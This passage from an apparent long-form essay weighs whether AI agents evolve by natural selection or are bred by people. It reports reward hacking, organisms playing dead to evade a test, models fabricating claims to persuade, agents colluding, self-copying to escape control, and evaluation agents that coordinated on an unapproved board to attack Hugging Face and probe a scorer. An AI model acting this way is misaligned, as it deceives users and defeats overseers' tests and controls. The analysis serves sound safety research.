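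Ofria's last repair nonetheless supports improving the measure, the usual response to reward hacking. He stopped relying on a separate test and measured the behaviour he cared about where it happened. This was possible because he could see every organism's copying rate and delete any organism immediately. The overseer of a commercial AI agent rarely has that much information or control.

The anecdote is also a real instance of the problem in the earlier audit example, where a check removed open offenders and left the concealed ones to multiply. The organisms did not know they were being tested, so their deception was of the reflex kind. The anecdote does not show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and they do not report how many of Ofria's organisms played dead or how long the trait took to evolve.

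A high score doesn't always help a trick to spread. In another anecdote, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks. This was reward hacking, but it gave the candidate no advantage over the others.

### A world without rewards

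The Harvard project that the Kempner Institute reported on in March 2026 used neither a score nor a test. The institute's report shows one of the project's worlds, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with 10,000 agents. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full design and describes populations of over 60,000.

A small neural network with no memory controls each agent. Agents have to find water, energy and "biomass", the material from which they make offspring. An agent with enough of these can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying stays in place. The population meets all three Lewontin conditions.

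In one type of world, the agents had to stay near the sea for water but could find biomass on a beach. Bejjani and colleagues describe a typical run in which the agents had no sense of direction. Those in the sea multiplied, but now and then some wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. As the beach filled with biomass, less and less remained in the water, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

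When the agents had a compass, the same decline began, but at around 150,000 steps some of them started making trips inland and returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population lasted the full 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues ran this experiment four times at each of five world sizes. Agents with a compass evolved these trips in every run in worlds of 256 by 256 cells or larger. Smaller populations were more likely to die out before evolving them.

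The researchers counted these successes by looking for falls of at least 10% in the biomass lying on land. This measurement had no effect on which agents lived or reproduced, so it did not select for anything, and agents could not exploit it as a proxy.

In some runs, agents could also attack, killing any others in the nine cells in front of them and then eating what the dead agents left behind. Agents that could see attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attempts succeeded. It is unclear how much of this success reflects skilled hunting, since blind agents sometimes had high success rates too, apparently because they crowded together.

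Hendrycks would call this killing selfish, and no one had rewarded it. But the researchers had given agents a way to kill and made the victims edible, so killing was already a profitable option, and selection favored it. Whether deployed AI agents will have profitable ways to harm others depends on their own environment, and a grid world provides very little evidence about that.

The term "reward hacking" doesn't apply here. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, told the Kempner Institute that his team wants to learn what agents and environments need for particular behaviours to emerge. A population that evolves to kill is as informative for that purpose as one that evolves to forage, and extinction is also a result. The agents are also extremely simple, with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers each, compared with billions in a small language model. They can't plan, use language or mislead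 a customer.

Walsman adds that larger populations are less likely to be wiped out by an early accident. This may matter for AI markets, where it isn't obvious whether to count agents or models. There may be millions of running agents but only a few dozen widely used models. If selection acts on models, luck could strongly affect which ones last.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. For each of 1,024 products, political candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who each chose the message they preferred.

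El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. They tested each model on new items and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The table gives results for training with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

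| Task | Model | Gain | Problem counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
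| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

False content became more common in five of the six rows. The most striking figure El and Zou report is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which started from a low base and went from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The exception was Llama on social media, where posts became both more popular and more accurate.

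El and Zou conclude that language models trade honesty for competitive success. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than their summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so correcting the mismatch makes the rise larger. Qwen's sales results are harder to reconcile with a trade-off. With the simpler training method, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely changed.

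Fine-tuning itself might explain some of this. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that training on the same amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness to a similar extent. El and Zou compare their trained models with untrained ones. A better comparison would be with models given the same amount of training on randomly chosen messages, because any remaining difference would come from the audience's preferences.

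The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models won about as often as before or more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections increased again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So models can become more persuasive without telling more falsehoods, at least with some audiences.

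Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulation. This result doesn't show that people preferred the false descriptions, and El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might check claims and punish sellers for false ones.

This experiment's design is much closer to ordinary training than to selection in a market. The same model wrote both competing messages. The audience's choice between them served as a score, and the researchers decided how to use it. No rival firm retrained its own model in response, so the experiment couldn't produce the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about.

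Whether the false claims count as reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure. *Moloch's Bargain* instructs the models to be truthful, so a model that wins by making up what a product is made of has failed at part of its task. If a less scrupulous seller wanted only sales, the model would have done exactly what its owner wanted, and the buyer would be harmed. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* calls this kind of harm a negative side effect, which it distinguishes from reward hacking.

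*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, although the task was different. Models played prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. The models were trained with GRPO, and the reward was the change in the juror's belief plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

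When the juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, training increased the average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a stubborn juror produced more fabrication than training against a neutral one. The models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two tasks they hadn't trained on. The same language model played the juror and counted the invented claims, which is one weakness of the experiment.

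These results support El and Zou's main claim, and Wei and colleagues explain them further. Across 8,800 trials, inventing or distorting evidence was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were some honest methods, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could strengthen whichever worked.

The researchers also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, but the models got worse at recognising them, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. By contrast, o3 told METR that its plan went against the user's intention. A model may fabricate more because it is less able to tell that it is fabricating, which is close to the self-deception Hendrycks worries about.

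Teaching models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. An overseer who controls the reward can use this remedy, but a seller who adopts it may lose customers to one who doesn't. Neither experiment included competing sellers.

### Agents that learn from earlier rounds

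Agents can also change after training by keeping a record of their actions and the results. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that this experience can push an agent away from the behaviour its developers trained into it. They distinguish this from reward hacking because it arises after deployment. However, their experiments used simulated tasks with rewards they had set.

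In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for working without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Han and colleagues gave agents experience with easy problems, which usually didn't require the tool, and then tested them on hard ones.

One model had received extra training to use the tool when appropriate. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% before any easy problems to 17.2% at the end, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The other three models changed in the same direction, though GPT-4.1-mini gave up the tool much less often.

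Han and colleagues describe this as a shift towards self-interested behaviour, but the figures above imply that the agents' average score on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 points to 1.97. The agents gained a little by using tools less and lost much more through wrong answers. This wasn't reward hacking, because they did worse at the intended task as well as on the score. No agent outcompeted another, either. The simplest explanation is that the agents learned a habit from easy problems and applied it to hard ones, where it didn't work.

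The second experiment is more relevant to the concerns about competition. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average whenever it was more likely than not to succeed.

Han and colleagues trained some models not to collude. When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, the best training method reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. But every agent could see what the others did and how it turned out. In one run, five of these trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged the other agents, and collusion often fell to almost nothing.

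The trained rule also lasted better in a third experiment, in which groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Agents trained to stick to their side kept doing so over six rounds, while untrained agents conceded more and more. Whether alignment wears off with experience therefore depends on what the experience rewards and how strongly.

Collusion spread through imitation, as did the test-cheating trick that Hu and colleagues studied. All eight agents continued to the next round regardless of what they did, so the whole increase in collusion belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

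A small change would introduce selection. Suppose agents were copied in proportion to their capital, and four of the eight colluded successfully. Their combined capital would grow from 4 units to 4.8, while the others' stayed at 4. Colluders would make up about 55% of the next generation instead of 50%, even if no agent had learned anything from the others.

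## Are today's AI agents under natural selection, or are they bred by people?

People still decide which commercial AI agents to build, copy and switch off. Hendrycks doesn't find this very reassuring, because he expects competition to push people towards selfish agents anyway. Boudry and Friederich think it changes what we should expect the agents to be like. Their reply to him was partly an argument with each other, since Friederich worried much more about AI than Boudry did. Friederich is now less worried that evolution will produce selfish AI, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before.

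### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the Lewontin conditions, but so can many populations that behave very differently from one another. To compare such populations, they use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolution by natural selection comes in degrees. He places each population in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions are features such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Populations range from near-textbook cases to ones that only just qualify. Boudry and Friederich's marginal examples include empires, which grow and conquer without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

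They think AI development is also some distance from the textbook case:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with occasional errors | Can be exact |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | Often from other lineages too |
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation | Mostly engineers, who partly understand what a change will do |
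| Choice of what continues | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Some of these differences matter more than others. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one error for every ten billion base pairs of DNA they copy, and those rare errors produce new variants for natural selection to act on. A copied model may contain no errors at all, so a population of copied agents might not vary until somebody edited it. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether the variation will come from copying errors or from designers. Hendrycks's account of AI development suggests it will come from designers, since he expects firms to adapt agents to different tasks, and this supports Boudry and Friederich's point that people direct the process.

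Directed variation may also be a reason for more concern, because it can change a population faster even as it makes the process less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, evolving AI could pass on traits it had acquired and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

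Boudry and Friederich's argument that tangled lineages weaken natural selection has a similar flaw. As they note, bacteria often exchange genes sideways. This is one way antibiotic resistance spreads, so a harmful trait can spread rapidly even when lineages are tangled. The cheating trick in the experiments by Hu and colleagues passed between coding agents in a similar way. Sideways borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but the trait may spread even if its original lineage doesn't win.

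Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. They argue that even if new variants arose at random, an intelligent selector would determine which kinds became common.

### Breeding and blind selection

The Lewontin conditions don't specify who or what makes some variants more successful than others. Darwin himself began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers before he turned to nature. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it makes no difference to whether the conditions hold. Their charge is that his argument needs it later on. Put in steps, the argument runs:

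1. AI systems vary, inherit traits, and differ in how much people copy them.
2. Any population like this evolves by natural selection.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
4. So AI systems will tend to become selfish.

Step 2 is true if "natural selection" includes breeding, but step 3 is well supported only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. If the term includes breeding in both steps, dogs are a counterexample to step 3. Dogs vary and inherit temperament, and people often kill those that attack humans or stop them from breeding, so most breeds have become gentler.

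Hendrycks could answer that his broad definition of selfishness covers gentle dogs too, since a cocker spaniel's floppy ears have helped to spread its genes. Boudry and Friederich discuss this way of talking, in which the spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by making it look cute. They call it misleading rather than strictly wrong, because we already understand why people breed cute dogs. It also doesn't help predict whether a spaniel will bite. If "selfish" is broad enough to make step 3 true of dogs, we can no longer conclude from step 4 that AI systems will seek power or resist people.

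Biologists usually decide whether a population is *domesticated* by asking who controls its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone *feral*. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this criterion they are not fully domesticated. AI systems are more thoroughly domesticated than cats. OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

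Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for killing, test how reliably each generation hit its targets, and choose which one to copy each time. Those systems would be fully domesticated and extremely dangerous. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and such dogs occasionally kill their owners. Calling AI systems domesticated means only that their breeders get traits related to what they select for, whether that is obedience or lethality.

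Even careful breeding doesn't remove all of an animal's wild traits. Boudry notes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and resist going to the vet, and cattle still struggle when frightened. He thinks AI systems shouldn't have any instinct for self-preservation, and they have no wild ancestor from which to inherit one. But he also explains language models' apparent deceptions by saying that they learned from text written by people, with all our faults. Developers therefore do have unwanted traits to breed out, although patterns learned from text are not instincts and may be easier to remove.

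### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks answers the comparison with breeding by arguing that competition limits what people can select. A dog breeder can keep breeding gentle dogs, but a firm that prefers cautious agents may lose its customers to a rival with bolder ones. The market then selects among the firms as well as among their agents.

Suppose that firms holding 80% of a market require a person to approve every payment their agents make, and the remaining firms don't. The careful firms grow by 5% a year and the others by 20%, so the less careful firms become the larger group in the eleventh year. This happens even though no firm has changed its view of what makes a good agent, and people chose every agent in the market for a reason. In practice the change would probably be faster, because careful firms would notice it and copy their rivals. A law requiring approval would stop it,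 since no firm could then gain by dropping the requirement.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human choice is enough to produce the outcome people want. It doesn't show which traits will win. Boudry and Friederich agree that competition can produce results nobody intended, but argue that its direction depends on what customers, regulators and courts reward.

They give two examples of risky technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much less dangerous, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers who care about safety. In 1988, a bomb on a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed people and exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power. Early critics expected that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety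 standards, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even including accidents.

Hendrycks accepts that competition can make a technology safer, so the two sides disagree about whether AI is enough like these cases. In aviation, the customers are on the plane, crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and people know which airline was involved. Boudry attributes the growing safety of nuclear power largely to public fear of radiation, which led to very strict regulation. Both industries show that outsiders can make it expensive to be unsafe, which is a reason to think the outcome for AI is still open. They don't show that buyers left to themselves will select for safety.

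Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from both technologies. First, it has many more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a short list of known failures, such as a reactor losing its coolant. They reply that many uses will also mean many kinds of test, each putting a separate pressure on the agents. Second, developers can't tell from a model's parameters how it will behave. They point out that farmers also bred plants for millennia without knowing about genes. This sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but breeding still wasn't blind selection.

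Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that if evaluators can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, they will have trouble finding rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged by outward traits. That is true, but a breeder's mistake is usually confined to some of the animals. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 10,000. There is a 90% chance that the developer sees no disaster and so can't select against the flaw, even while selecting for other traits. If copies of the agent then carry out ten million tasks a day, they will cause about a hundred disasters a day.

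Hendrycks also expects rivalry between states to loosen human control. Boudry replies that even hostile governments don't want AI systems that pursue their own ends, because such systems could turn on their makers. But a government might accept that risk without wanting it. Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems if they grant them more autonomy, and certain defeat otherwise. Leaders who granted it would be breeding AI systems to win the war, and the danger would be a side effect.

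### Many breeders and no breeding programme

Boudry quotes and answers a further objection from the original paper by Müller and his co-authors. They said that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas hobbyists, customers and competitors can all copy and modify a model whose files are public. A company may select a model for docility, and a social media platform may then select its descendants for how long they keep people scrolling. They thought this looked more like ecology than husbandry.

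Boudry replies that husbandry usually looked like this too. Thousands of medieval farmers, with no central breeding programme, produced our crops and dog breeds through separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that varied breeders tend to produce varied results, so a market with many kinds of customer may be less likely to converge on a single selfish type. The platform is run for profit, and it does harm in the way tobacco companies do when they design cigarettes to be addictive.

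The point about variety holds for traits on which buyers disagree. If one firm wants a chatty agent and another wants a terse one, both kinds survive. The point is weaker for traits that help with nearly any job. A law firm, a hospital and a games studio may want very different agents, but each may get more work out of an agent with wider access to its files. Selection could then favour wider access in all three.

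Between deliberate breeding and natural selection, Darwin placed *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best and alter the breed without meaning to. This seems the most accurate description of today's market for AI agents. Each buyer has a purpose, as Boudry says, but together their choices may produce a trend that no one intended, which is what worries Hendrycks.

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that nobody had modeled the question properly. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model in which people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least for a while, and can offer those systems contracts.

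The first feature is easy to express with the Price equation. If people copy agents in proportion to how much the agents please them, ruthlessness spreads only if the more ruthless of the available agents please people more. Cowen doubted that they would, since he doesn't look for ruthless research assistants. He allowed that the answer depends on the job, and wondered whether the danger would come from finance bots. A trader may be pleased with an agent that is ruthless towards everybody else, so a useful model must distinguish the people who choose an agent from the people it affects.

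Economists have long studied how contracts can get good work from somebody whose effort the owner can't observe. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a firm can save it 100 by searching harder, which costs the agent 30. If the agent receives a fifth of the savings, it gains only 20, so it doesn't bother. If it pays the firm a fixed fee and keeps all the savings, it gains 100 from searching harder, so it does, and the firm can set the fee so that both come out ahead. This works perfectly for an agent that cares only about its average income. An agent that dislikes risk would not want its whole income to depend on the savings, so the firm would have to pay it more steadily and accept less effort. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in agents that shirked altogether, which would reintroduce selection.

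Today's agents have no income of their own to lose, so the closest equivalent to a contract is the firm's decision to renew or replace them. The firm selects agents by a score, which has to be something it can measure. An agent judged by reported savings could inflate the prices it claims to have avoided. Cowen's second feature would therefore make the agents less dangerous only to the extent that the firm's measure was sound. Where it wasn't, the result would be ordinary reward hacking.

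His demand is still mostly unmet. Eicher's simulations come closer to meeting it than anything in Hendrycks's original argument, because their models spread by scoring well on a test that people might set. But the simulations use one test for everyone, so they leave out the variety of buyers that Cowen and Boudry consider important.

### Deception and the charge of circularity

Unlike a dog, an AI agent that understood its situation might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. It could behave meekly while people were deciding whether to copy it, then pursue its own ends afterwards. Hendrycks raises this possibility, and Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent of this kind would try to subvert its domestication.

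Boudry and Friederich object that the story starts with an agent that is already selfish. The agent hides its motives from the breeder because it wants to survive, so its deception can't explain how it came to want that. For the story to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They don't rule out that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way, but they reject natural selection as the explanation.

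The scheming-agent argument can fairly be called circular, but selection can spread deception without any prior motive. The programs that played dead in Ofria's test, for example, had no wish to survive. Selection would still need a long build-up that designers fail to stop. Ofria needed more than one attempt to stop his programs, but they went through very many generations with little to prevent them from copying themselves. A company that releases a few models a year gives selection far fewer opportunities and has time to investigate each model.

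Boudry has since gone further, arguing in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in the biological sense requires a stake. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more common when the trick works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is only continuing a story in which a character would deceive. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that face "survival pressures".

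This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, written a few months earlier, which reassured readers that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, since laboratories retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. If a lineage spreads less after its deception is exposed, then its propagation does depend on how it deceives people, and a lineage that misleads them without being exposed avoids that setback. Drexler's description fits training better than it fits the market, where customers keep or drop whole products.

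In the earlier article, Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that successive models have scored better on alignment tests. Boudry calls this domestication "working as advertised". That may be right, but scores would also rise if models were getting better at recognising tests, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by scores alone. Evidence from ordinary use, where the agent has no reason to think it is being tested, would be much stronger.

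### If AI systems went feral

Everyone in this exchange thinks AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich illustrate the extreme case with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. An army wants the perfect soldier, so it walls off a huge jungle containing a robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners program it to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich expect that after many generations such robots would resist being switched off.

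AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily be under natural selection. An intelligent system that could redesign itself might plan its own evolution, choosing which features to keep. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. Their question is a reason to doubt the Darwinian description of a very advanced AI, but they don't present it as a reason to feel safer, and it isn't one.

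They disagree with Müller and colleagues mainly about how close we are to evolvable AI. Müller and colleagues call an AI system *evolvable* if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think current methods may soon produce such systems. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Since the agents are code, an agent that improves at coding may also improve at modifying its successors.

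Boudry checked the original description of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that an agent's success depends largely on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Because people chose both sets, he counts the system as a case of breeding, which seems right. If its agents learned to score well on those problems without becoming better programmers, we would call that reward hacking.

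The evidence on self-copying is more troubling. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint which reported that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit instructions. They also cite a 2026 preprint which reported that language models have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They claim that this ability could allow a transition to uncontrolled evolution, but not that the ability itself evolved.

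Copying alone isn't enough for natural selection. If a thousand copies are identical, only luck in where each one ends up can affect which survive. The copies must also differ in lasting ways that affect their survival. An agent that rewrote its own instructions before copying itself could produce those differences, so the step from copying to selection may be small, but a successful test of self-copying doesn't show that selection is happening.

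Attempts to remove feral systems could leave survivors that are harder to remove. Suppose a million copies are running, and 1,000 of them are of a kind that hides well. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of those that hide well, and a second clean-up deletes the same proportions before any copies can multiply. About 100 ordinary copies and 250 that hide well remain, so the share that hides well has risen from 0.1% to about 71%.

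| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After two | about 100 | 250 | about 71% |

Müller and colleagues would point to the last column, which they compare to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Boudry accepts the comparison but would point to the total, which has fallen from a million to about 350. He expects an arms race without a final victory, in which docile AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and Boudry adds that computer viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. A feral AI would also have to steal computing power from owners who wanted it for something else, and the theft would be difficult to hide.

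The history of computer viruses is weaker support than it appears. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of things that copy themselves without a source of variation. If they are right, we have learned a good deal from forty years of viruses about how defenders cope with software that criminals redesign, but very little about how they would cope with software that evolved.

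The two sides draw different practical conclusions from this uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that we should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though the disease itself carried a higher risk of them. He nonetheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

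### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these categories because at first sight it resembles what people fear from feral AI. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

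Two of the Lewontin conditions may well have held. Some agents joined the attack and others didn't, so their behavior varied. They could also pass tactics to one another through the board, and imitation counts as a form of inheritance. It is much less clear that they differed in fitness, which would require that joining the attack made agents last longer or give rise to more agents than the rest. The number of participants isn't evidence of this, because a tactic can spread from one agent to 700 by message while every agent keeps running, as collusion did on a smaller scale in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

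METR's finding about the motive also points away from selection. The attack seemed to be aimed primarily at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than at stealing the answers. The agents were taking a scored test, and OpenAI could say what it had wanted the score to measure. Reward hacking, or at least an attempt to prepare for it, describes this better than a struggle for survival does. The number of agents matters because it affects how quickly and widely one agent's idea could spread to the rest.

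Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a more detailed check than the Lewontin conditions. They would ask whether a system of agents has five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- it has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- rewards, benchmarks, markets or the need to survive favour some variants over others
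- it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services

The Hugging Face agents had the last of these, and the shared record on the board could have served as the second. But benchmarks count as a selection pressure on this list, so a company's ordinary training process could have most of the five. The list identifies systems in which some kind of evolution could happen. To tell breeding from blind selection, we would still have to ask who decides what gets copied.

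By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, the agents were probably still domesticated. A company had set up the evaluation they ran in, even though it had lost control of what they were doing. If OpenAI had then trained a new model on the highest-scoring runs, it might have accidentally bred the tactics into later models. To show that selection was also acting among the agents themselves, an investigator would need to find from records that agents in the attack started other agents or kept them running more often than agents outside it did.

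## What counts as failure when the only measure is survival?

If an investigator found that the agents attacking Hugging Face ran for longer, or started more copies, than the agents that stayed out, that would be evidence of selection. It wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, because whatever selection favours, good or bad, lasts longer or leaves more copies.

Reward hacking has a *failure criterion*, a rule for deciding whether a system or population has gone wrong. It has gone wrong if the score has risen while the true objective has suffered. This rule may be hard to apply, but in the compiler case Zhao and colleagues only had to run the hidden tests. Selection has only fitness, with no separate objective to compare it with, so any trait that spreads has succeeded by the only available standard. When rule-breaking agents took over the population in our earlier example, we could call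 that a bad result only because we had assumed that the rule was worth keeping.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem. People often define a safety failure as an identifiable fault or a departure from intended behaviour, but nobody can specify either in advance for a system that keeps producing new things. The paper therefore defines safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks systematically, even when the system's products are new. This usefully shifts attention from the system to the people running it, but they still need some idea of what a bad outcome would be before they can identify a risk of one.

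### Malfunction without a designer

Biologists also need to talk about failure in things that nobody designed. Medicine would make little sense if we couldn't call a heart that can't pump defective. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a well-known account of how this is possible, in which a trait's *proper function* is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so a heart that pumped silently would still be healthy.

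So selection does supply a kind of standard, because an individual can fail to do what selection favoured in its ancestors. But it is often the wrong standard for people worried about harm. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many of these eggs look like the host's own. The resemblance functions to deceive the host, so an egg the host recognises and throws out has malfunctioned. If AI agents came to spread by misleading their buyers, misleading buyers would be their proper function by this standard, and an honest agent would be defective.

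Even this limited standard is disputed. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argues that malfunction is impossible on historical accounts like Neander's. Roughly, if a thing must have the favoured capacity to belong to a functional kind, then a thing without that capacity isn't a member of the kind and so can't be a malfunctioning one. *Malfunction Defended* responds by proposing two conditions for membership that a trait can meet and still malfunction.

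The same puzzle arises when we count variants of AI agents. If a careful refund agent stops asking for confirmation, we count one more quick agent. To call it a broken careful agent, we need an independent reason to class it with the careful ones, such as its seller's description of what it should do.

Cancer is a more promising model because the winners of its selection process are plainly a failure. A tumour cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants. Lean and Plutynski (2016), in *The Evolution of Failure*, explain cancer as a by-product of selection at other levels of organisation that is itself subject to selection at several levels. We can call a tumour a failure because its cells belong to a body and disrupt the functions of that body's tissues. Selection among animals gave the liver its function, but no comparable process has given one to a market for AI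 agents, so people have to supply the standard for failure themselves.

Thomas and colleagues, in their discussion of "selection for function", call an arrangement "functional" if its organisation helps it to persist, and they include tumours among the typical cases. They add that a feature with local disadvantages may persist if it stabilises the whole. This is a reasonable way to describe what lasts, but it would be a perverse criterion for failure because it leaves out the body. A tumour that survived treatment would count as more functional than one that shrank.

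### What would not be selfish?

Hendrycks's term "selfishness" seems to fill the gap. If a population of AI agents is becoming more selfish, that sounds like a population going wrong. He applies the term to behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, and we have already met two of his examples: automating people's jobs, and creating infrastructure that only AI can run. His list also includes AI systems that:

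- are charming, attractive or funny, or imitate a dead relative, so that users grow attached to them
- remove the settings people would use to cut down on a product
- help people to build AI that performs better but is harder to interpret
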